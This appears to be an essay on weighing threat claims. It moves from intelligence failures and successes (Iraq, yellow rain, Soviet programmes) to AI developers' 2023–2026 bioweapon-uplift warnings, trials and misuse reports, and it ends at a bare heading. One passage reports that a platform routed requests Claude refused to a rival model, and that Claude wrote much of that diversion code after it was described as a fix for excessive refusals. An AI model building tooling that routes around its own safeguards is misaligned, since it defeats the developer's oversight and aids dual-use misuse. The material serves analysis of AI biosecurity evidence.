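Checking a source's access worked well for Pasechnik, whose milling machine was still in his institute when the visitors came. It would have worked for Curveball too, since his former supervisors knew that he had lost his job. But the source must have access to the particular thing claimed. The Lao pilot in the yellow rain affair had fired the suspect rockets himself and could only guess what was in them. Sources without direct access can also be right, as were the émigrés who reported the Sverdlovsk accident from hearsay.

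Officials can also fail to use a good source. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run Iraq's weapons programmes before he defected in 1995. He told interviewers that Iraq had destroyed its old chemical and biological stocks and that the programmes were moribund. But the public heard that he had said the programmes were continuing. Jervis cannot explain who spread the false version or why analysts paid so little attention to the true one. An outsider who correctly judged Kamel an excellent source would still have drawn the wrong conclusion from the public version.

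Alibek, by contrast, was at first disbelieved. Smithson (2025), in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, a comparison of the Soviet and Iraqi efforts, recounts that an American army scientist dismissed his description of engineered germs as "sheer fantasy". Officials began to believe him only after a veteran of the old American programme joined the interviews. The CIA and the Pentagon also thought he exaggerated the quantities. Western visitors later found ten 20,000-litre fermenters in one building at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, which could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax in ten months. That capacity makes his figures less far-fetched, but it does not prove that the Soviets produced those amounts.

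Independent corroboration has separated sound threat claims from inflated ones more reliably than access to the secret evidence has. Commercial satellite images and local residents confirmed the Russian build-up around Ukraine without relying on Washington. Corroboration failed worst in the yellow rain affair, when two laboratories agreed about the tissue of a dead Khmer Rouge soldier, but their findings could not show that anyone had attacked him.

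Reports from different informants can also depend on the same assumption. American analysts let doubtful evidence of one Iraqi weapon strengthen doubtful evidence of another. Jervis defends this up to a point, because a ruler who is secretly making one banned weapon is more likely to be making others, and several weak reports can add up to a strong case. But he faults the agencies for not making this reasoning explicit. The reasoning fails if analysts believed each report mainly because they already assumed that Saddam was hiding something.

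### Wording and detail

Analysts' caveats are a good sign when they reach ministers intact. In 2008 American officials expressed high confidence that al-Kibar was a reactor but low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium. In the case of Iraq, the caveats were lost before they reached ministers, and British officials hoped that the prestige of secrecy would make unsupported claims persuasive. FPRI's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011), an essay by the political scientist Joshua Rovner for the American think tank, quotes a member of the prime minister's communications staff on the draft dossier of 2002: "The more we advertise that unsupported assertions…come from intelligence, the better."

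A claim stated without caveats can still be right. Just before the 1991 war, the CIA reported that Iraq had deployed a "militarily significant number" of germ-filled bombs and rockets. Experts who saw the Western intelligence of those years told Smithson that it rested "more on probabilities than evidence". But Iraq did have germ-filled weapons, although their fuses would probably have destroyed or wasted most of the contents.

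A claim can also change meaning without losing any caveats. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, testified that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Wiggins (2025) recounts that in June she complained that people had taken her testimony out of context, and agreed with the president that Iran could produce one "within weeks to months". Both statements could be true, because the first was about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon and the second was about how soon it could. A listener who missed the difference would think the intelligence had become far more alarming.

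Precise detail is useful only if someone can test it before the audience has to act. The forecast that Russia would invade by early 2022 met that condition. Curveball's account of seven trucks and 12 dead workers could not be tested in time, but its detail made him more convincing. The British dossier's best-known detail, that Iraq could use some of its chemical and biological weapons within 45 minutes, came from a single uncorroborated source. Jervis adds that the claim referred to short-range battlefield weapons, a fact that Tony Blair, the prime minister, did not mention. Keeping such weapons ready would have made most sense as a defence against sudden attack.

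### Dissent and second tests

The October 2002 estimate openly recorded several disagreements and was still wrong, so looking for suppressed dissent, such as Henoch's doubts about Curveball, would not always expose an inflated claim. The Energy Department, which knew most about centrifuges, disputed the CIA's view of the tubes but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Nobody pressed it to say what other evidence supported that conclusion. George Tenet, the CIA's director, apparently learned of the dispute only while officials were writing the estimate.

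Agreement among analysts is also a poor guide to whether a claim is true. Jervis suspects that analysts agree as often when they are right as when they are wrong, because people often agree for good reasons. American agencies broadly agreed about Ukraine, for example. It is more useful to ask whether the conclusion would still be supported without the disputed evidence than to ask whether anyone dissented.

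Letting outsiders repeat the test is the most demanding step a claimant can take, and Britain took it after Salisbury. It can also improve the claimant's work. In the 1990s, American photo analysts objected when UN inspectors in Iraq contradicted them. The chief inspector, Rolf Ekéus, arranged for both groups to study the pictures together, and Smithson reports that the analysts' interpretations improved once people who had been inside the buildings explained them.

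The claimant also has to accept what outside checks find. Washington let allied laboratories test its yellow rain samples, but kept repeating the charge after the laboratories found nothing. When UN inspectors returned to Iraq in the winter of 2002 to 2003, they found nothing at a site that American intelligence considered a key germ-weapons facility, and saw workers making artillery rockets from the aluminium tubes. Neither American nor British agencies seriously reconsidered their estimates.

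### What the accused does

Moscow's arrest of Mirzayanov and its lies about Sverdlovsk both pointed towards the truth. Iraq in 2002 had an equally suspicious record of lying to inspectors, but it had no weapons. In his UN speech Powell quoted intercepted orders telling Iraqi bases to remove all traces of banned weapons, which analysts took as concealment. As Jervis points out, a government trying to prove that it had given up the weapons might issue the same order. If innocent and guilty governments are about equally likely to issue it, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the intercepts provide almost no evidence of weapons.

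Saddam may have wanted to look guilty. Smithson quotes him telling his officers in 1984 that bombing an enemy might achieve 40% of the desired effect and threatening to bomb him 60%, so "why hit him?" He had chemical weapons at the time, so the remark suggests but doesn't prove that he had a motive to bluff later.

Smithson compares the Soviet and Iraqi programmes mainly on signs other than technology, such as motives, organisation, safety and military plans. The two had so little in common that an analyst who expected a secret programme to be large, safe or sensible would have missed Iraq's. The Soviet programme employed about 65,000 people under layers of committees, and its scientists had orders not to discuss their work with the laboratory next door. Iraq's had about 500 people, who answered to Saddam through a handful of men, and it filled munitions in buildings without basic containment.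 It also made a weapon from aflatoxin, a mould poison that can take 40 years to cause cancer.

Visible security was also an unreliable guide. In 1991 American planners chose suspected germ-weapons targets partly by their fences, guard towers and ventilation. Al-Hakam, Iraq's purpose-built germ factory, was heavily guarded, but nobody had identified it, so the Americans did not bomb it. They did destroy a baby-milk plant that had no part in the programme.

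Smithson also points to Iraq's authoritarian government and earlier use of chemical weapons as signs that the country might have germ weapons. These are good reasons to investigate further, but both applied to Iraq in 2002, when it had no programme, as much as in 1990, when it did. A comparison of two real programmes cannot show how many countries without one share these traits.

### Whether political pressure inflates claims

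*Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization* (Rovner 2008) proposes an "oversell" model to explain why leaders would risk a scandal by trying to change an estimate they could usually ignore. Leaders committed to a controversial policy need public support, and an agency's endorsement is unusually persuasive because outsiders cannot see its evidence. The model predicts that leaders will push for whatever estimate supports the policy, even one that makes the enemy look smaller, as Lyndon Johnson's administration needed over Vietnam in 1967.

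Rovner thinks pressure changed the content of the Iraq estimates as well as their tone. In an FPRI essay, he dates the change to the summer of 2002, when policymakers who had tolerated disagreement began repeatedly asking analysts the same questions. Earlier estimates had put Iraq's chemical stockpile at no more than 100 tons. The October estimate raised the upper limit to 500 tons, based on the size of the stockpile before the 1991 war rather than new information.

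Jervis first held much the same view but abandoned it. His best argument is that the White House pressed the CIA at least as hard to link Saddam with al-Qaeda as it did on weapons, so hard that the agency's head of analysis threatened to resign, and the CIA still refused to say they had a working alliance. He also notes that the State Department and the Air Force, whose intelligence staffs worked closest to policymakers, dissented on parts of the weapons estimate. Curveball's reports and the CIA's reading of the tubes both preceded the push for war. Foreign services, including those of countries that opposed the war, reached similar conclusions.

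Thomas Powers, a writer on intelligence, disputed this in an exchange with Jervis in The New York Review of Books. He denied that Russia, France, Canada and Germany had shared the American view, and argued that late pressure was what mattered, because the agencies wrote the estimate late. He also thought the error was too large and too convenient to be innocent. That last argument is weak, since Curveball could have produced a large and convenient error without any pressure from the White House.

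The al-Qaeda comparison is strong evidence that analysts could resist pressure, but they were confident about that subject. Jervis concedes that a vice president's certainty might sway analysts who were unsure, and on germ weapons they already leaned towards the answer the vice president wanted. Jervis and Rovner also disagree about the chemical estimate, which Jervis attributes to new reports. Both could be partly right if new reports suggested that production had resumed and analysts then reused an old total.

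Jervis and Rovner agree that politicization affected the analysis in the final months before the war. Jervis calls the failure to reconsider after the inspectors returned "politicization late in the day", because analysts saw that war was coming and stopped looking hard at the evidence. Rovner adds that an agency that has published a bold claim cannot revise it without publicly admitting it was wrong.

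Pfiffner, a political scientist, writes that Bush's officials accepted conclusions that suited them without scrutiny and challenged or bypassed the rest. This can inflate a threat even if no analyst distorts a judgment. Suppose analysts make 20 honest mistakes, ten overstating the danger and ten understating it. If officials who want an alarming answer demand a second look only at the ones that understate it, and analysts then correct eight of those, ten of the remaining 12 mistakes will overstate the danger.

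How intelligence agencies are organised may matter as much as political pressure. Vogel (2013) argues in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger* that social factors in laboratories and agencies, as well as in politics, shaped American assessments of germ weapons, including Iraq's supposed mobile laboratories. The CIA had gathered its technical specialists in WINPAC, the centre that championed Curveball. Such specialists are good at judging whether a device could work, but may neglect whether particular people could build and run it.

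Vogel's *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis* uses an experiment from 2002 to show that written instructions are often not enough. Scientists in New York built a polio virus from commercially available materials, and commentators feared that anyone could copy them. But the work depended on judging by sight and feel when one ingredient was ready, and people without that skill failed even with the written procedure and free access to materials.

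Vogel wants social scientists to work alongside the technical experts. Jervis agrees that specialists on Iraq had too small a part in the weapons estimates, but doubts that a larger one would have changed much. Doubting a country's practical skill can also mislead analysts. Soviet laboratories often lacked the best equipment, but thousands of scientists, working patiently for years, still produced weapons that Western experts found hard to believe.

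Pressure towards alarm does not reliably predict inflation. It was present in six of the 11 cases, and the claims in three of those six were right. In 1990 the first President Bush was seeking support for a war when he warned of Iraq's nuclear ambitions, and Iraq was indeed trying to build a bomb. In the 2002 case on Iraq, pressure probably did the most harm by removing doubts from the wording and discouraging reconsideration. Its effect on what analysts first believed is much less certain.

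### How much 11 cases can support

The claim was right in all four cases where the main pressure was towards calm or silence. Chance could explain this, since seven of the 11 claims were right overall. Four claims picked at random would all be right about 11% of the time. If an author tried seven unrelated and useless cues, each present in four cases, there would be about a 54% chance that at least one did as well by luck.

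The labels are also debatable. The missile gap claim was unwelcome to President Eisenhower but welcome to the Democrats who wanted to replace him. If it is labelled as going against pressure, the score falls to four out of five, and a result at least that good would occur by chance about 35% of the time. Anyone who labels these cases already knows how they ended, which makes it tempting to settle doubtful labels in favour of a neat pattern.

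Jervis warns that studying only failures cannot show what caused them, because the same features may be just as common among successes. Including successes helps with that problem but does not remove the selection bias. One clear exception among these cases is enough to disprove a rule such as "a guilty manner means a guilty government", but the cases cannot supply a trustworthy likelihood ratio for any cue.

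### The cues in order

This order is a judgment. It puts first the cues that a dishonest or mistaken claimant would find hardest to satisfy.

1. **Outsiders repeated the test, and the claimant accepted the result.** Many true claims fail this, as Pasechnik's did in 1990, because the accused country is closed or the source needs protection.
2. **The supporting evidence has a separate origin.** Two laboratories agreed about the Khmer Rouge soldier, and the yellow rain charge was still wrong.
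3. **Someone confirmed the source's access to the thing itself.** The first reports from Sverdlovsk were hearsay and were right.
4. **The claim could fail by a known date.** This helps with invasions, but hardly at all with hidden laboratories.
5. **The caveats survived.** The CIA's blunt warning about Iraqi germ weapons in 1991 had thin support and was broadly true.
6. **The claim was unwelcome to the government making or hearing it.** So was the missile gap.
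7. **The claimant answered its own dissenters.** Outsiders seldom see the argument, and the Iraq estimate printed dissents without resolving them.
8. **The accused behaved as if guilty.** Iraq did so in 2002 with nothing left to hide.

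## AI developers' warnings about biological weapons, 2023 to 2026

AI developers' warnings about biological weapons concern their own products, mainly the large language models behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. The question is how much a model increases a person's ability to do harm compared with search engines, libraries and other tools they already have. This increase is called uplift. For example, a model that accurately reproduces a textbook gives little uplift to someone who owns the textbook.

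### Beginners and experts

The warnings concern both beginners and experts. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, says that specialists at first expected chatbots to "raise the floor" by giving beginners knowledge they lacked. They expected specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, to "raise the ceiling" by letting experts do new things. The paper argues that this division is breaking down because AI agents that write software could help people modify or build the specialised tools.

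The two leading developers set separate thresholds for the two kinds of user. In 2025 these were roughly as follows.

| Company | Threshold for beginners | Threshold for experts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon | Substantially helps state programmes that already have expert teams |
| OpenAI | Meaningfully helps novices to create a known threat | Enables an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat |

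Evidence about one threshold is of little use in judging the other. A model might save a virologist a week of reading and still leave a beginner unable to keep cells alive. Most of the biosecurity experts interviewed for Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an overview from early 2026, worried more about sophisticated users than about novices. The overview also reports that when Google and Anthropic asked experts to try to get dangerous help from their models, the models generally sped up the experts' research but would have confused novices with flattery, missing detail and poor strategic judgment.

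### Unpublished tests, 2023

In July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that his company had spent six months testing its models with biosecurity experts. He said that models at the time could fill in some of the steps of making a biological weapon that are hard to learn from books, though incompletely and unreliably. He extrapolated that there was a substantial risk that models would fill in all the missing steps within two to three years, which would allow many more people to carry out large attacks.

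Officials also heard similar warnings in private. Bloomberg later reported that Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist who had tested Claude for Anthropic, took a box of test tubes to a White House briefing that year to show what a chatbot had helped him plan. Anthropic published how many hours its experts had spent and a general summary of their findings, but withheld the questions, the answers and the experts' scores, saying these could help an attacker.

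The experts had direct access to the model, so they were well placed to judge what it could do in 2023. But the alarming part of Amodei's testimony was his forecast about future models, which nobody could test yet. The forecast's rough deadline passed in July 2026. The absence of an attack does not refute the forecast, because it was about what models would be able to do.

Early published tests found little evidence that AI models helped people plan biological attacks. In January 2024 OpenAI published a study in which 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about making a biological threat, some with the internet alone and some with GPT-4 as well. GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by an average of 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. The RAND Corporation had teams write attack plans and found no significant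 difference between the plans of teams with a model and those without. Both studies tested planning on paper, using models that were soon out of date.

### Safeguards for a danger nobody could rule out, 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models. Its chief scientist told TIME that the newest models might be able to help would-be terrorists create a bioweapon or engineer a pandemic (Perrigo, 2025). The company's formal position was milder, that it had not established that Opus 4 could give a beginner dangerous help but could no longer rule this out. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (Anthropic, 2025) called the stricter safeguards a "precautionary decision".

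Anthropic published results from a test in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Opus 4 scored an average of 63%, against 25% for those with only the internet. Outsiders could not see the plans or the marking scheme, and they could not tell how many of the better plans would have worked, since a plan can score well and still fail in the laboratory.

OpenAI reached a similar position in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks online. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it switched on its stronger safeguards.

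These were sensible precautions, like gas masks for troops bound for Iraq, but they are weaker as evidence of danger, since a company may be unable to rule out a risk only because its tests are poor. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a model would give novices serious help. Suppose also that its developer would fail to rule this out for 90% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless ones. An announcement that the developer cannot rule out the risk then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and raises the outsider's estimate only to about 27%.

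### Newer models, less reassurance

Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing its tests and safeguards. The cards give scores on many biology tests but withhold most of the questions. Transformer recounts that in December 2025 OpenAI described its GPT-5.2 model as "on the cusp" of helping novices create severe biological harm. The company had used the same phrase about an earlier system in February 2025. Both statements may have been fair at the time, but a model can stay "on the cusp" for a long time without anyone being able to show that the phrase was wrong.

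Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 with the safeguards meant for the beginner threshold, and did not think the model needed those for the next level. In the system card, the company said it was "not sure" how uplift in a test translated into uplift in the real world. It also acknowledged "a limited understanding of the threat actors", partly because governments restrict information about them. Anthropic therefore lacked much of the intelligence that would show whether its warning was realistic, and outsiders had only partial access to its tests.

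By September 2026 Anthropic had also become less sure that its models could not help experts. It said its tests of 2025 models, including Opus 4, "clearly showed" that they could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. That later reassurance was consistent with Anthropic's public worry about Opus 4 in 2025, which was about beginners. But Anthropic no longer gave the same assurance for its current models, and it launched Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that restrict a wide range of biology questions with both peaceful and harmful uses.

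### Five cases from Claude's users

Until September 2026, the evidence had come mainly from tests. On 10 September, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which gave accounts of real users. Its biology section describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for dual-use research, meaning research whose results could serve both peaceful and harmful ends. Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before.

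| Case | Research | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Altering chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in work planned for a military institute | Anthropic's filters blocked the grant application; Claude later helped edit research write-ups |
| 2 | How bird flu adapts to mammals | Older, weaker models helped with planning, data analysis and editing over several weeks |
| 3 | How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour |
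| 4 | A catalogue of animal venoms, with software to design new molecules, aimed at painkillers and other drugs | Helped, largely unblocked |
| 5 | Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Helped, largely unblocked, and kept the toxins' identities vague in progress reports when asked |

Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries. It said it had also withheld the specific biological agents and techniques, but it named chikungunya and gave the families of the other viruses, so it presumably meant finer details. Its reason, which intelligence agencies seldom need to give, was that the people involved were working scientists, it did not assert that they intended harm, and naming them or their laboratories might endanger them.

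In the first and most detailed case, a classifier that Anthropic uses to screen conversations for dangerous biology blocked a request in May for help with a grant application. The application proposed gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. The work would have made the virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform hid its users' location and sent requests that Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. Claude then wrote much of the code that diverted sensitive requests elsewhere, because the platform's developers described it as a fix for excessive refusals.

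Anthropic had two reasons for suspicion in this case, the content and the military institute, and the content is the stronger one. Anthropic also inferred from the write-ups it saw later that the research had gone beyond a proposal, though those documents described the changes as weakening the virus. That description might have been a disguise or an accurate account of a different experiment, and an outsider without the documents cannot tell which.

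In the bird flu case, Anthropic judged that Claude had given limited help, much of it clerical, because the classifier had restricted the researcher to the company's weakest models. Anthropic thought the laboratory probably had the virus. If so, the research could have been dangerous even if Claude added little to the danger. The case is better evidence that such laboratories want to use Claude than that Claude makes them more capable.

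Anthropic's filters stopped the chikungunya application, but in the last three cases Claude gave the help, and Anthropic closed the accounts it had linked to them afterwards. Headlines saying that Anthropic had "blocked" efforts to build weapons therefore overstated what its safeguards had done. Anthropic explained that it had designed its classifier to keep beginners away from known, potentially catastrophic weapons, not to stop experts working on new toxins, which might become medicines. It concluded that only verified users should have access to the most advanced biological capabilities.

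### Thirty days and 35 efforts

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity that it associated with "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were "ordinary civilian science", and some had notable dual-use potential. Anthropic did not say how many had that potential, how many institutions or conversations it had searched, or what counted as an effort.

The number of ordinary projects is useful because it shows what else scientists at the suspected institutions were doing, but "most" of the 35 could mean 30 or 18. If 30 were ordinary, the other five could be the few unusual projects expected from a large, innocent scientific workforce. If only 18 were, the sweep would look more troubling. The five published cases don't settle the number, because Anthropic says the cases in its report are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical misuse.

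Even an exact count would lack a comparison, because nobody outside the company knows how often scientists at similar institutions in the United States or Europe ask Claude for the same kind of help. A count of dual-use projects at Western military medical institutes, for example, would show whether the suspected projects were unusual. A similar lack of comparison weakened the yellow rain blood tests.

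### Could the research belong to a weapons programme?

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that nobody could determine "what, if any, relationship this research had" to a state weapons programme. All the germs involved already cause disease somewhere, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. Armed forces, including America's, also study infections to protect their troops. To judge a project, Koblentz would want the researcher's publications, the institution's affiliations, the funding, and separate evidence that the country had a weapons programme. Anthropic had withheld the names outsiders would need to look up any of this.

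Anthropic gave more weight to how the researchers had concealed themselves. They had used intermediaries, false accounts or US servers, and one had a privacy-focused e-mail provider and an automatically generated username. Koblentz agreed that secrecy can be a sign of a weapons programme, but said it could equally come from scientists wanting the best tools for their careers. An expert who asked Gounder for anonymity said the cases were "compatible with legitimate researchers" getting around a block on their country.

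Getting around Anthropic's block on a country is almost no evidence that a user is working on weapons, because everyone in Anthropic's sample who used Claude from a blocked country had to do it, including anyone studying vaccines. Hiding a toxin's identity from the readers of a progress report is stronger evidence, because it wasn't needed to reach Claude, although scientists also hide unpublished results from rivals.

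In partial reply, Anthropic argued that sophisticated users disguise their aims and that the researchers themselves may not know what their work is for. It cited Biopreparat, the Soviet agency where, according to Alibek, some scientists learned the true purpose of their work only after promotion to an inner circle. This is a real precedent and a good reason not to clear a project merely because it looks medical. But an innocent appearance must still count slightly in a project's favour, because innocent projects nearly always have one. Otherwise nothing could count against the suspicion, as with the Soviet submarine detector that Team B suspected existed.

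### Praise, and what outsiders still can't check

Tom Inglesby, director of the Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins University, praised Anthropic both for spotting the attempts and for making them public. But he said it was bad news that these efforts were voluntary and that no US policy required developers to assess their models for biological risks to national security. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, made the same complaint to Common Dreams, saying the country was "counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction". This criticism applies even if all five projects were innocent.

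Gounder noted that Anthropic had not said which rival model received the chikungunya requests, whether that model answered them, or what the projects in the 30-day sweep were. Without seeing the conversations, outside virologists can't judge whether the help was clerical, as Anthropic said of the bird flu case, or whether another laboratory would have viewed the science differently.

*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, a New York Times story by Volz, says two outside experts read the report before publication. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official responsible for defence against biological weapons, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, saw real-world support for the fear that bad actors were covertly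 using AI. Neither statement independently corroborates the report if the experts relied on Anthropic's account of the conversations, and reviewing a report is not the same as auditing its evidence.

Weber claimed much more than Anthropic did. In the same article Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, said that "what we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised". Some press coverage was also more definite than Anthropic's account.

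| Who | Description |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, on the five cases | Research that "could support" weapons development, with no claim of intent |
| Washington Examiner | Researchers used the models "to develop biological weapons" |
| Anthropic, on the 30-day sweep | About 35 efforts, mostly "ordinary civilian science" |
| CNN | About 35 efforts "with potentially concerning activity" |

The second row comes from the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*, and the last from McPhillips, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. CNN also reported that Anthropic was unsure of the scientists' intentions. Unlike the lost caveats on Iraq, Anthropic's were in the published report, so anyone could compare the news coverage with the original. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) pointed out in Axios, in *How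 AI makes biological research more dangerous*, that the company had explicitly said the cases were not evidence of imminent biological threats uplifted by Claude.

Some of the evidence from outside the companies is also secret. *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, a New York Times investigation by Dance, relied on conversations that scientists had held with several companies' chatbots. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, supplied some of them but thought others too dangerous to share. Because the companies did not choose the transcripts, they are independent evidence that chatbots will discuss how to make biological weapons. The transcripts can't show whether a beginner could follow the advice.

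### 153 beginners in a laboratory

Open experiments can test the uplift claim without revealing a company's secrets. The largest was a randomised trial that Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, ran from June to August 2025. By then AI models were beating specialists in written tests. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Nobody knew whether such models would help an untrained person do laboratory work.

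*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The companies' safety classifiers were off. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They received safety training and a list of goals but no protocols, and had to work out which materials they needed. The tasks modelled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a stand-in. Assessors judged the results without knowing who had used AI.

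Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) finished all three core tasks. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

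The gap just missed the usual standard for statistical significance among all participants but met it among regular attenders. People with AI also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. Across the tasks, a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI users found their chatbots less helpful by the eighth week than they had in the second.

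A trial with so few finishers could easily miss a real effect. If ten people with AI had finished, twice as many as in the other group, the difference would still not have been significant. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not originally planned. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* fairly describes the result as giving "some confidence there was not a large effect".

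### Whose mistakes were they?

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans cast doubt on the view, which many readers took the trial to prove, that hands-on laboratory skill was protecting the world from chatbots. They and colleagues at RAND and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic risks, went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations.

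The task began with a choice of materials and method, which participants could make entirely at a computer. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having requested the right ones. Only 12, about one in five, went on to succeed, so most appeared to have failed at the practical work.

But many of the 56 had asked for several items, of which only some were right. The notebooks showed what people actually used in their last attempt:

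1. 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials, including the four already counted as wrong. That left 33.
2. Four of those 33 used the wrong method, which left 29 with an approach that could have worked.
3. Twelve of the 29 succeeded, or 41%.

The AI models had often given wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and are much better at answering badly worded questions, which beginners tend to ask.

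This makes the trial less reassuring about newer models, though it is hard to say by how much. If all 60 had started with a workable approach and 41% had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who spotted the right approach despite bad advice may also have been better at the manual work. Even if successes doubled, that would be on only one of several tasks, and a beginner has to complete them all. A good next step would be to repeat the trial with 2026 models and a new group of beginners.

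### Tests at a computer, and a pilot at Los Alamos

A second large study found far more uplift, but its participants did no laboratory work. Scale Labs, the research arm of an AI data company, ran it with SecureBio and academics at Oxford and Berkeley. Novices answered eight sets of biology questions relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets for which expert scores existed. AI models working alone often scored even higher, which suggests that the novices weren't making full use of them. About 90% said they had little difficulty obtaining sensitive information despite the safeguards.

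The essay *Novice Uplift?* objects that the 4.16 multiplier hides a low starting point. Accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so most answers were still wrong. The ratio of those rounded figures is about 3.4, and the 4.16 presumably comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between tasks. The essay adds that the only set of questions that really tested dual-use ability gave the noisiest results.

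The two studies measured different things, so their results do not contradict each other. AI can greatly improve a beginner's answers without much improving their pipetting. The reanalysis suggests how the two might connect, since with better answers at the computer, more people would have started lab work with a plan that could work. These findings are not fully independent, because SecureBio worked on both the computer study and the reanalysis, and also introduced the virology test on which o3 did so well.

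A pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government weapons laboratory, also tried to measure practical skill. Employees with no laboratory experience attempted a routine exercise with bacteria over several days, some with an AI reasoning model and some with only the internet. Hong and colleagues class the pilot among earlier hands-on studies that were short or had ten or fewer participants. The pilot is more useful as a lesson in running such trials than as a measure of how much AI helps, and its organisers warned that these studies can take months to plan.

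### Why last year's results go stale

The Active Site trial ended in August 2025, its results appeared in February 2026, and the reanalysis followed in November. Developers had released several generations of models in the meantime. A null result for the models of mid-2025 limits how much anyone should have feared those models. It can't show that Claude Fable 5 is harmless in a beginner's hands, particularly now that newer models no longer make some of the errors that held participants back.

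It can't show the opposite either. Better scores on computer-based tests prove that one obstacle has shrunk, but the others may not have. Results from the two kinds of test can differ widely. In the original trial, models that had outscored virologists on written tests did not increase the number of beginners who completed the core tasks.

If a trial takes six months to run and publish, a company can answer every result that fails to support its warning by pointing to a newer model. The claim is still testable because someone can repeat the trial with that model, and Active Site argues for regular measurement in real laboratories. It would also help if developers said beforehand what result would make them withdraw a warning, such as no gain in completed tasks among a large enough group with the safety filters off.

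The trials also provide almost no evidence about the expert threshold. All the participants at Active Site were beginners, whereas a state laboratory of the kind Anthropic described already has trained staff. To test uplift to experts, researchers would have to measure whether professional virologists work faster or attempt harder projects with AI, but nobody should carry out the most relevant projects for a test.

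### What government bodies say

Official bodies broadly share the companies' concern. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 warned that AI could give malicious people new ways to make harmful pathogens, and called for checks on customers who order synthetic DNA. The plan was a policy statement and presented no new evidence of uplift.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has come closer to providing some. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 said that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recovering a virus as those using only the internet. The institute does not sell AI models, and its result is similar in size to that of the Scale Labs study. But it too measures what people can write down, and the Active Site trial showed how much can go wrong after that.

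In the United States, developers can still choose whether to consult the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation about risks, according to Bettelheim and Owens. Bettelheim and Owens also cite a September 2026 survey of more than 100 national security experts, in which 70% said AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon or will do so within two to three years. Because that figure combines two different answers, it doesn't show how many experts think AI already raises the risk. Most of those experts had presumably read the same company warnings as everyone else.

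## How an AI developer's position differs from an intelligence agency's

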